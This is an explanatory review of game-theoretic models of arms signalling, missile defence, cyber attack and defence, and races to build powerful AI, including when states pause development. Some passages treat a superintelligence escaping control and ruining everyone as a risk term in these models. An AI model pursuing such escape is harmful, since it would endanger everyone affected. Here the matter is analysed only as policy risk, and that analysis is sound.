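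Yoder argues that reassurances are systematically harder to make credible than threats, partly because power changes over time. A rising state with hostile aims benefits from cooperating until it is stronger, so its cooperation now is weak evidence of how it will act later. In the early 2000s, American observers could not tell whether China was cooperating because it accepted the existing order or because cooperation allowed it to keep growing. A rising state's threats are easier to believe because it will be more willing to fight as it gains power. If AI shifts power quickly, a state that expects to gain a lot from it will find it especially difficult to reassure rivals, because its restraint today would be poor evidence of what it would do with much better systems.

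A peaceful state also takes a risk when it tries to reassure a rival. A leader who publicly vows to defend a territory suffers politically only if he backs down, so a leader who means it loses nothing by making the vow. Leaders can't make a promise of restraint credible in the same way, because voters seldom punish them for being too tough on a rival. Instead, a peaceful state usually has to give up forces, which leaves it more exposed to all other states. Defensive weapons avoid this risk when they are both efficient and recognisable, but Yoder agrees with Montgomery that many hostile states would then buy them too.

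The rival may also misjudge the motive. Yoder's example is China's reluctance to contribute to global public goods, which might reflect a plan to overturn the American-led order or just a wish to free-ride on others' contributions. A pause in AI development would be similarly ambiguous, because B might attribute it to caution, a shortage of chips or a secret programme elsewhere. Yoder claims only that reassurance faces obstacles that threats do not, not that it is impossible.

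Unlike most signals, a shield still protects A if B ignores the message. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation on military mobilisation, makes this argument about preparations for war. Theorists usually rate such preparations as an inefficient signal because a state pays for them whatever happens. But they also protect the state if deterrence fails, and are worth more to a state that doubts deterrence will work.

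### How restraint and protection can make a state look weak

In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, the states most likely to signal good will by not arming are weak ones and those that would be especially harmed by an arms race or a war. A rival that sees restraint therefore has reason to think the state is both less hostile and more likely to be weak. In the example above, A's restraint lowers B's estimate of the chance that A is hostile from 30% to 15%. Suppose B also thinks that A is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that weak states hold back 70% of the time and strong ones 40%. Then A's restraint also raises B's estimate of the chance that A is weak from 50% to 64%.

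Whether this hurts A depends on what B wants. If B only wants to be safe, it benefits from having a weak and peaceful neighbour, but if it wants something A has, it now has more reason to press for it. Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* models the second case, in which two states have a real conflict of interest and at least one is unsure whether the other can sustain higher military spending. In the model, arms races come from this uncertainty. If A cuts its spending, B may conclude that A can no longer afford to compete, so A has a reason to keep spending apart from the weapons' military value.

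The absence of a build-up is not always a sign of weakness, though. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2009) begins with the American decision to continue into North Korea in the autumn of 1950. American officials judged the risk of Chinese intervention negligible because China had not moved large forces south of the Yalu River, mobilised its economy or prepared Beijing for air raids. More than 300,000 Chinese soldiers then entered North Korea in secret, marching through the mountains and hiding from aircraft by day. In late November American commanders thought they faced at most about 70,000, and the Chinese counter-attack shattered their offensive.

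If China wanted to keep the Americans away from its border, it seems odd that it hid the army that might have deterred them. Slantchev's explanation is that a strong state has conflicting aims. It wants to look strong while bargaining but weak if there is going to be a war, so that its enemy comes unprepared.

In his model, A demands a share of some prize. B accepts or fights, and before fighting it decides whether to pay for extra forces. For illustration, suppose that a strong A would beat an unprepared B 90% of the time and a prepared B 70% of the time, while a weak A would beat an unprepared B 20% of the time and a prepared B 15% of the time. Each side loses the equivalent of 5% of the prize if they fight, and B spends another 10% if it prepares. B initially thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak.

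The model then has an equilibrium in which a weak A demands 48% of the prize. A strong A demands 85% half of the time and copies the weak A's 48% demand the other half. B refuses the large demand 92% of the time and prepares before it fights. It refuses the small demand half of the time and fights unprepared. A strong A gets 67% of the prize on average from either demand, because the smaller demand gets it less if B accepts but more if B fights, since B is unprepared.

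B learns only a little from a modest demand. Its estimated probability that A is strong falls from 50% to 33%, whereas a naive observer would put it at zero.

Feints also become less common as surprise becomes more damaging, because B arms as a precaution when it has more to lose by being unprepared, and the feint then fails. Slantchev adds that democracies may be at a disadvantage because they find it hard to hide their determination.

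This applies better to troops than to most protective measures. An army can hide its movements by marching at night, but a government that leaves its cities without shelters to look weak will not have them when war comes. If a rival sees no sign of protection that takes years to build, it can more reasonably conclude that the state is unprotected, though not that the state is unwilling to fight.

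Protecting a site can also reveal that it is vulnerable. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell 2007) considers a defender that knows which of its sites are vulnerable and an attacker that does not. Suppose A has two ports, each worth 100, and an attack would succeed 60% of the time at the first and 30% at the second. An attacker that can't tell them apart picks one at random, so A's average loss is 45. A then posts extra guards at the first port, cutting the attacker's chance there to 50%. If the attacker takes the guards as a sign of weakness, it always attacks the first port, and A's average loss rises to 50. If the guards had cut the chance to 35%, posting them would have helped A, because its average loss would have fallen to 35 even with every attack aimed at the first port.

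Powell finds that secrecy generally matters more than protecting the more vulnerable site when that site is no easier to improve than the others. The defender then divides its resources in the same way whatever it knows about its weak points. When weak sites are easier to improve, it may be worth protecting them openly. A state could apply the same reasoning to power grids, laboratories and data centres. It could set the same minimum level of protection everywhere, so that protecting a site would not reveal that it is weak, but it would also have to pay to protect sites that barely need it.

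Strong protection, unlike a hurried repair, can be worth advertising. Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2009), in *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers*, find that owners of well-protected computer systems can deter attackers by making the protection visible, because an attacker who wants money moves on to an easier target. A state cannot count on this deterrence if its rival wants to harm it in particular.

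### Why a rival may fear a purely defensive shield

B can fear A's defences even if it reads them correctly. Suppose B has 100 nuclear warheads and A has eight interceptors, each of which stops one warhead. If B attacks first, 92 warheads arrive, and A is destroyed almost as thoroughly as without the interceptors. But if A attacks first and destroys 90 of B's warheads on the ground, B has only ten left to retaliate with. The interceptors stop eight of them, and two arrive.

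| | Warheads B launches | Arrive without a shield | Arrive with eight interceptors | Arrive if half the interceptors miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks first | 100 | 100 | 92 | 96 |
| B retaliates after A's first strike | 10 | 10 | 2 | 6 |

The shield reduces the damage to A by 8% if B strikes first and by 80% if A does, so to B it looks like equipment for a first strike. Glaser and Fetter (2016) describe such a strategy for the United States and China, in which American forces would attack China's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, then use missile defences against whatever China managed to launch. A may not intend to strike first, but B has to plan for the possibility.

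B can respond by building more warheads. To be sure that ten arrive after a first strike, B now needs 18 to survive. If A can still destroy nine out of ten, B needs 180 warheads instead of 100, so it must build 80 more to offset eight interceptors. B could instead hide its missiles better, so that 18% survive instead of 10%. It could also prepare to launch faster. In their 2001 article, Glaser and Fetter warn that Russian reactions to an American shield could make an accidental launch more likely, and that the shield would probably not protect against one.

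B could instead strike first in a crisis, when 92 of its warheads would arrive rather than two. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American research institute, says the United States has traditionally left itself open to a large Russian or Chinese attack to avoid both dangers, an arms race and pressure to strike first.

Missile defenses threaten small nuclear forces the most. In 2001, China had only about 20 intercontinental missiles with one warhead each. Eight working interceptors could have stopped 40% of them even if the United States had not struck first. In their 2001 article, Glaser and Fetter therefore saw fewer ways to reassure China than Russia. They advised American leaders to expect a Chinese build-up and to persuade the public that it would not be a sign of bad intentions. Otherwise, the United States would probably have treated China's response as new evidence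 that it needed missile defenses.

They also doubted that the system would work, because a country able to build long-range missiles could add decoys or other countermeasures. But a rival may still fear a poor shield. Russia could expect the first interceptors to lead to more, and B also has to allow for future improvements in A's ability to attack. If AI helped A find 95 of B's warheads instead of 90, the same eight interceptors would be enough to stop the remaining five.

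B has reason to worry about the shield even if A would never launch a first strike. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) analyzes crises in which neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war but events could get out of control. Each side applies pressure by letting the risk rise until one backs down. A state's resolve is the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it will accept to prevail.

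Suppose prevailing over B is worth 10 points to A, and A would lose 100 points if a nuclear weapon landed on its territory, whoever prevails. Without a missile shield, A will accept up to a 10% risk of an attack. If a shield stops half of all attacks, A will accept up to 20%. B is now more likely to give way, which is what supporters of missile defence hope for, but if nobody gives way, the chance that B launches can be twice as high.

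In this simple case, the chance that a weapon lands on A is at most 10% with or without the shield. But in Powell's fuller analysis, where the states are unsure of each other's resolve, a defence is likely to raise both the risk of an attack on the United States and the risk that a weapon gets through, unless it is extremely effective. These risks rise because leaders, who understand the shield correctly, press harder when they have it. Powell also expects defences to increase American freedom of action only modestly unless they are very good.

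### How attackers respond in two models of cybersecurity

Research on computer security treats the attacker's response in more detail. In the model of Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, the defender chooses how much to spend and the attacker then decides how many times to try to break in. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, then y attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − s)^y. The attacker gains G from a break-in and pays c for each attempt, so it chooses y to make

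G[1 − (1 − s)^y] − cy

as large as possible.

Ebel and Mitra illustrate this with a break-in worth ten times the cost of one attempt and an undefended system that fails 75% of the time. Their formulas give the following results. (The number of attempts is a measure of effort, so it need not be whole.)

| Defensive effort | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts the attacker makes | Chance of a break-in |
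|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% |
| 1 | 38% | 3.3 | 79% |
| 2 | 25% | 3.7 | 65% |
| 4 | 15% | 3.0 | 38% |
| 6 | 11% | 1.1 | 12% |
| 6.9 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% |

At first, better defence brings more attacks. Against an undefended system, two attempts are nearly certain to succeed, so a third would be a waste. Moderate defences make further attempts necessary but still worthwhile. Once defensive effort passes about 2.2, the attacker begins to give up, and at 6.9, which Ebel and Mitra call the price of deterrence, even a single attempt costs the attacker more than it is likely to gain.

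The defender becomes safer at every step, even when the number of attacks rises. Early spending lowers the chance of a break-in from 93% to 65%, but a government that judged that spending by the number of attacks would conclude that it had backfired.

Half-measures are still poor value here. Suppose a break-in would cost the defender 10 and each unit of effort costs 1. The defender's total expected cost is 9.3 with no defence, 8.5 with two units and 6.9 at the threshold, so it should spend enough to reach the threshold. With other values, it may do better to spend a moderate amount or nothing, and a small change in the system's initial vulnerability can move the best choice from one extreme to another. Ebel and Mitra compare this with an older model in which the attacker does not respond and the defender should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. The defender should generally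 spend more against an attacker who does respond.

Ebel and Mitra adapted the model from a military one that RAND researchers worked on around 1951. They conjecture that the end of the Cold War may have followed the same curve, with the Soviet Union matching American spending until it could no longer afford to, but the model does not test this.

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker whose AI makes attacks more powerful and also erodes the defences it meets, for example by learning to evade a detection system. Because the AI can erode only defences that exist, more defence gives the attacker more reason to invest, up to a point.

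Suppose the chance of a break-in starts out even and defences erode quickly. In one calculation from the model's equations, a small investment in offensive AI adds 2.7 times as much to the chance of a break-in against a moderately defended system as against one with no AI defences. If the defences are twenty times stronger than moderate, the same investment adds less than it would against no AI defences. Without erosion, the value of the investment would fall from the start as defences grew. As in Ebel and Mitra's model, the attacker's effort can rise and then fall as defences grow. But if defences erode quickly enough, the attacker keeps investing heavily and both sides settle into an expensive contest.

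Bono's main result concerns organisations with many systems to protect. He compares how much an extra unit of attacking AI raises the chance of a break-in with how much an extra unit of defensive AI lowers it. A ratio below 1 favours the defender. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 for one system. With ten systems and a fixed capacity to process warnings, it rises to 5 if the defender learns nothing about one system from attacks on another. If a warning is half as useful for the other systems as for the one that produced it, the ratio is about 0.9, and if it is equally useful for all of them, the ratio returns to 0.5.

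Sharing information therefore removes the penalty for having many targets, but attackers can still erode defences, and more defence still makes erosion more valuable. Bono also argues, outside the formal model, that separate organisations share too little because each bears the cost of sharing and gets only part of the benefit. They may also spend too much on private protection, which works partly by diverting attackers to others.

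Some of this carries over to states. Any rival that weighs costs against gains could plausibly increase its attack effort at first, then reduce it as defences grow. This suggests that a state that stops building its defences halfway, alarmed by the reaction, may provoke its rival without reaching the point where the rival gives up.

A state may be unable to build enough defence to end all attacks. If the prize in Ebel and Mitra's example is worth ten times as much to the attacker, the defence needed to end all attacks rises from 6.9 to about 74. A state that regards its rival as a mortal danger values the prize far more than a thief does. Bono says that when defences improve, governments attacking important targets will probably switch to simpler methods rather than give up. The better defences still help if those methods do less damage.

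Sharing security information works well between allies but badly between rivals. If state A tells a software company about a flaw, the company fixes it for rival B as well, and A loses a way into B's networks. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us* models this choice between fixing flaws and stockpiling them. In both of its games, at least one state has an incentive to stockpile, so an arrangement where both states only defend themselves is not stable.

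The largest difference is that a hacker has no reason to fear a well-defended bank. The bank will not attack the hacker once it is secure, so the hacker considers only whether a break-in is still worth the effort. B must also consider what A will do once B can no longer hurt it. Enough protection might persuade B both that attacking A is pointless and that it must act before the protection is complete. The cybersecurity models include only the first effect, so they give too hopeful a picture of how a nuclear-armed rival would respond to a strong shield. They fit better where protection does little to help A attack, as with vaccines, repaired software and sturdier power grids.

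## Models of AI races in which precautions cost speed

A state that delays an AI system to test it gives its rival more time to get ahead. The delay gives the rival little to fear, unlike a missile shield, which can frighten it. A race to the bottom can follow. Most models of such races are about companies, but the reasoning also applies to states.

### How a close race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care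 who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose A's capability is 0.2 higher than B's, both know it, and e = 0.5. If both took every precaution, A would win and the payoffs would be 1 for A and 0.5 for B. But B can do better by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which lets it finish first and get almost 0.8. A then has to cut its own safety to retake the lead, B cuts again, and so on.

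The cuts stop when B no longer gains by overtaking. If A's safety is s, B has to cut its own safety to just below s − 0.2 to overtake, and winning is then worth about s − 0.2 to B. Letting A win is worth 0.5s to B. The two are equal at s = 0.4, so A wins with a 60% chance of disaster. A's average payoff is 0.4 and B's is 0.2, less than half of what each would get if both took full precautions.

In general, the winner's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is therefore:

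| A's lead in capability | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The result in the top row is hard to believe as a forecast because it follows from the assumption that the smallest difference in score decides the whole race. Under that assumption, two equal teams always have a reason to cut precautions a little more.

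When all capabilities are known, the winner only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, so adding a weak third team doesn't change the risk. More teams still raise the risk on average because they make a close runner-up more likely. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from 0.67 to 0.33 and, at e = 1, raises the average risk of disaster from 42% to 67%.

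Armstrong and colleagues also find that the race is safer when teams know less about each other's capabilities and their own. With the same values and two teams, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if everything is public. Governments should be wary of treating this as a case for secrecy, because *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work in which revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk. The exception is a highly rivalrous race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory, which is close to what Armstrong and colleagues assume.

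Lower enmity always helps in this model, and rivals can lower it by sharing the prize. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) consider a pledge by every competitor to give part of any winnings to good causes. If A and B each pledge half, and both value the causes as much as they would value keeping the money, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and A's safety in the worked example doubles to 0.8. If they value the causes only 60% as much, A's safety still rises to 0.64. The pledge may be hard to enforce, since Bova and colleagues note that the winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts. It would be even harder to hold a victorious state to its promise.

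### States that can wait until they know more

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that can wait before using a technology, unlike the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, which make one choice and cannot wait. In each period, a state either waits or uses the technology, at full power or in a weaker version that it understands better. Using more power raises the state's chance of winning but also the risk of a disaster that harms both states. States move up through three levels of knowledge by chance, and a state at the top level can use the technology without risk. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

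Governments have faced a trade-off between speed and safety before. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This made a fast response more certain, but he knew it also made an accidental nuclear war more likely.

The trade-off is steep when full power is much more dangerous than the weaker version. A steep trade-off sounds like bad news, but it can make the race safer because states then avoid full power. Stafford and colleagues give an example in which e is 0.3, the weaker version carries a 5% risk each time a state uses it, and one state starts ahead. Solving their equations for four levels of risk at full power gives:

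| Risk in each use at full power | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 19% | The frontrunner uses the weaker version, and both use full power if the laggard catches up | 10% |
| 16% | Both use full power at once | 17% |
| 8% | Both use full power at once | 9% |

Engineers who reduced the risk at full power from 22% to 16% would more than quadruple the danger, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. They think it could happen with fully autonomous weapons. Major powers have held back from fielding these weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, but partial improvements might persuade governments to deploy them while substantial risks remain.

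Safety improvements are less likely to backfire when enmity is high, because the states are already using their most powerful versions. A modest advance in safety may therefore do more good between bitter enemies than between mild rivals, although in the model more enmity never lowers the risk of disaster and often raises it.

A state's position in the race also affects the risk it accepts. Suppose a laggard's best AI system carries an 11% risk of disaster, while a state with more knowledge could get the same performance at a 1% risk. The laggard waits unless it dreads losing and its system has a reasonable chance of working, in which case it accepts the 11% risk. The frontrunner may then take more risk too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

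Catching up can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. A desperate laggard that catches up no longer has to take the 11% gamble. But a laggard that would otherwise have waited becomes a serious contender, and both states start taking risks. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a team that catches up learns nothing about how to use its technology safely, so a smaller lead always means less safety when capabilities are public.

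Stafford and colleagues are cautious about using this result to justify helping a laggard or holding one back. They suggest that reducing enmity, or using rewards and penalties to discourage both sides from deploying, may work better. Where several equilibria are possible, their results describe the least dangerous one, so a race between real rivals could be more dangerous.

### The safety tax and the price of computing power

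Jensen and colleagues ask what happens when computing power gets cheaper. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's performance, so a small lead brings only a small advantage. Performance p and safety s are

p = B × (computing power spent on performance)^β

s = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α × p^(−θ)

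Here s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance. A and B are constants, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The safety tax is θ. When θ is high, a more powerful system is much harder to make safe.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and computing power becomes cheap enough that a developer buys four times as much and splits it between performance and safety in the same proportions as before. Performance doubles. The extra safety work doubles the odds of avoiding disaster, but the increase in performance divides them by 2^θ. A developer that started with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster ends with 85% at θ = 0.5, 80% at θ = 1 and 74% at θ = 1.5.

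When developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes AI safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it. Jensen and colleagues find that this still holds when developers change how they divide their computing power, but they tested many combinations of values rather than proving it. It is uncertain whether θ is above or below α/β for real AI. They cite evidence that results on some safety benchmarks improve with computing power, but researchers have studied this far less than how performance improves.

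Governments often help one developer, such as a national champion, instead of lowering the price for all. In this model, a large enough subsidy makes the race very safe, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can take precautions without falling behind. A small subsidy can do harm. A plain-language summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, explains that a slight lead can be especially dangerous because trailing developers may give up safety to catch up.

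Subsidising the more careful developer can fail for the same reason. Its rival cuts corners to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to offset the added danger. The summary concludes that changing prices is not a very promising way to improve safety, and that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work better.

These results depend on a prize of fixed size. If a better AI were also worth more, a developer far ahead of its rivals would still have a reason to put speed before safety.

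### More resources and racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value.

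When competitors are few, more resources can make AGI safer, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A rivalry between two states may still involve many competitors, because each state can contain several companies that are also racing one another.

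Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI below the critical number, but above it they expect to lose and race anyway. This probably helps to explain why resources have opposite effects above and below that number, since a firm that expects to gain has that gain to protect.

Racing at an expected loss can be rational, as a simple example shows. Suppose a disaster would cost states A and B 100 each. If one state races alone, the chance of disaster is 40%. If both race, it is 45%, and each has an even chance of winning if there is no disaster. A's average payoff depends on the prize:

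| | Prize worth 100 | Prize worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 |
| Only A races | 20 | −10 |
| Both race | −18 | −31 |
| Only B races | −40 | −40 |

If B races, A does better by racing too, whichever prize is at stake, because B has already created most of the danger. Joining adds little to that danger and gives A a chance of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the cancellation effect, because a disaster that would hit everyone cancels out when each competitor compares its options. The paper's remedies include private liability, a cost that does not cancel out because it falls on whoever deploys an unsafe system. Liability is easier to impose on a company than on a state.

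If B holds back, A still races when the prize is 100 but holds back when it is 50. The first case is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a trust dilemma. Two governments could agree on the chance of a disaster and still disagree about which game they are playing, because they value winning differently.

### Which assumptions produce the race to the bottom

The rivalry formula U = m − ψn, a state's own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, can be extended to cover accidents. Suppose a precaution costs a state 10 units of capability and reduces the expected damage from accidents by h units for each state. A state that takes the precaution alone gains h − 10. If both take it, each gains

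2h − 10(1 − ψ).

At ψ = 0.8, both sides are better off if they both take the precaution when h is more than 1, but neither takes it alone unless h is more than 10. The race to the bottom therefore occurs when h is between 1 and 10.

The first expression does not contain ψ because A's precautions do not affect B's capability, so A's best choice is the same however much it fears B. Greater rivalry only increases what the two states lose by failing to act together. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, enmity changes what each team does, because a team that speeds up can take the prize from its rival.

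Shared harm is enough to produce the problem without any rivalry. At ψ = 0, a precaution worth between 5 and 10 would benefit both states, but neither takes it alone because half the benefit goes to the other. A prize for coming first is also enough. Stafford and colleagues get the same main results when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the contest and the shared danger as separate sources of pressure and adds a third, discounting (giving less weight to later gains and losses).

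The prize for coming first may be smaller than these models assume. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms deploy too early when the first mover has an advantage. But firms may also wait too long, because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experiments. If Arbel and Tokson are right that competitors soon copy most advances in AI, this delay deserves more attention than it usually gets in models of races.

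### When precautions make AI more useful

All of these races become milder if precautions slow development less. In *Racing to the Precipice*, complete safety reduces capability by one unit. If it reduces capability by k units instead, the winner's safety becomes its lead divided by ke. In the worked example, where A leads by 0.2 and e is 0.5, lowering k from 1 to 0.5 doubles A's safety from 0.4 to 0.8, and A takes full precautions when k is 0.4.

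However, if A and B have equal capabilities, reducing the performance lost to precautions does not make the race safer. The model predicts no safety at all if precautions reduce performance by any amount, because each side can still win by being slightly less careful. Only precautions that leave performance unchanged or improve it remove this incentive.

Some precautions may help a company compete. Jensen and colleagues allow θ to be low or even negative when only safe systems perform well. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were fast but unsafe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls checking AI output a "primary production technology", because a company can sell only results that its customers trust. The first widely used AI systems produced text, images and short pieces of code, which people could check in seconds.

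The same paper predicts that checking will become harder as AI takes on longer tasks. It argues that competition will then push companies to deploy systems they have not checked. The companies' measured output would rise while hidden errors accumulated.

Whether a precaution carries a safety tax also depends on which danger it addresses. A test that catches everyday mistakes makes a system more useful to a bank or an army, and both would pay for it. A safeguard against a rare loss of control has no benefit that users would notice in most years, so it still carries the tax. Competition could therefore make AI more reliable in ordinary use while leaving the risk of catastrophe almost unchanged.

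A state may not want to share a precaution that also raises capability. If a method makes A's AI both safer and stronger, A adopts it whatever B does, and B has a reason to match. But suppose sharing the method would add 5 units to B's capability. At ψ = 0.8, A would lose 4 units of security, so A shares only if safer AI in B's hands reduces A's expected damage by more than 4 units. A state that finds a flaw in software used by both sides faces a similar choice about whether to disclose it.

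Faster safety research does not guarantee a safer race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, and they risk disaster whenever their AI advances beyond what they know how to make safe. Racing at full speed can remain an equilibrium even when safety knowledge grows almost as fast as AI can advance and the firms are able to pause.

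## Models of stopping alone and stopping by agreement

In most models of AI races, a state decides how careful to be while it keeps racing, but it could also stop. People who object that a rival would carry on may mean that a state loses by stopping alone, or that it would gain by cheating even if its rival stopped too, and only the second is an argument against an agreement.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* gives conditions for stopping alone and for stopping by agreement. Edward Roussel of KU Leuven and six colleagues released it in May 2026, and it has not been peer reviewed. Two of the seven also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another, Leonard Dung, co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*.

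### When a pause pays

In the model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races takes ordinary precautions, and if it wins, there is a 15% risk that its superintelligence escapes control and ruins everyone. A state that pauses halts for a time to make its system completely safe. It falls behind but stays in the contest and may still win. Four quantities determine the better choice:

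- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead at the start.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control, C, is the harm a disaster does to each state, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. At W = 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 0, so C = 5 means that disaster is worse than defeat by five times the difference between defeat and victory.
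- Uncertainty, σ, measures how far luck can outweigh a lead.

The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster of this kind.

If A and B are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1, the paper's formulas give the following chances.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A finishes first 50% of the time; no risk of disaster | A finishes first 18% of the time; 12% risk |
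| A races | A finishes first 82% of the time; 12% risk | A finishes first 50% of the time; 15% risk |

If B pauses, A gets 0.5 on average by pausing too and 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) by racing, so pausing is better once C, the harm from a disaster, is above 1.6. If B races, A gets 0.182 − 0.1226C by pausing and 0.425 − 0.15C by racing, so pausing is better only when C is above 8.9. A disaster therefore has to be more than five times as bad to justify pausing alone as to justify pausing together. By pausing alone, A loses most of its chance of winning but lowers the risk of disaster only from 15% to 12%, because B will probably win anyway.

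Below 1.6, both states race, although both would prefer a mutual pause. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, both pause without needing any assurance.

A fourth outcome appears when one state is well ahead. The last column below is for a frontrunner that would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike.

| Outcome | Equal states | Clear frontrunner |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
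| Trust dilemma | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

The frontrunner can pause alone because it still finishes first 62% of the time, and pausing cuts the risk of disaster from 15% to under 6%. The laggard uses the pause to try to overtake unless it fears disaster more. A clear lead therefore removes the need for trust, but it raises the lowest cost of disaster at which both states can pause from 1.6 to 3.6.

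The thresholds move a good deal with the assumptions. For equal states they are:

| Change to the example | Pausing together pays above | Pausing alone pays above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Pausing alone does not become less attractive in the last row, despite the smaller risk, because a single number in the model sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. A racer that runs a third of the risk therefore also gains only a third of the head start. Real precautions may reduce the risk without reducing the head start by the same proportion.

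Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. In their formula, however, one of the two states always wins, and σ represents only uncertainty about which. They acknowledge that the model also leaves out repeated choices by governments, races among more than two states, and the possibility that a losing state later builds its own system and causes the disaster itself.

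They also argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. This argument is the weakest part of the paper. A poll that finds 61% of Americans think AI threatens humanity is little evidence of whether they think disaster is twice as bad as losing to China or ten times as bad. President Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

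### The case that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) derive the trust dilemma without estimating any costs. They adopt two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They don't defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should expect racing to be ruinous.

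The first danger is war. A system that could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent would threaten that rival's survival, so the rival has a reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the system is finished. The rival might not attack if it hadn't noticed the danger, but then the racing state would have no reason to race. The racing state might also avoid an attack by keeping its project secret, which is hard for something so large. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for precautions. Preventing rivals from stealing the work would give them more reason to attack, but if they could steal it, the racing state would lose its lead.

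The second danger is loss of control. To overpower every other army and AI system, a superintelligence would have to improve too fast for anyone to catch up, which would leave the least time to work out how to control it. The third danger is that the few people in charge of the system would have the same decisive advantage over their own country's courts, voters and legislature as over foreign armies.

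If a race is that dangerous, each state prefers joint restraint even to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back, 1 to each if both race, 2 to a state that races alone and 0 to the one it leaves behind. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give a similar pattern for equal states, and they imply that an agreement needs less verification when the disaster would be worse. A state needs to be 79% confident that its rival will pause when C is 2, but only 20% confident when C is 5.

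Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state should build superintelligence. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, with results just as bad for the United States. The United States should therefore build, despite the risk to humanity. An agreement would change this conclusion only if it lowered the 20% risk from China to below 10%.

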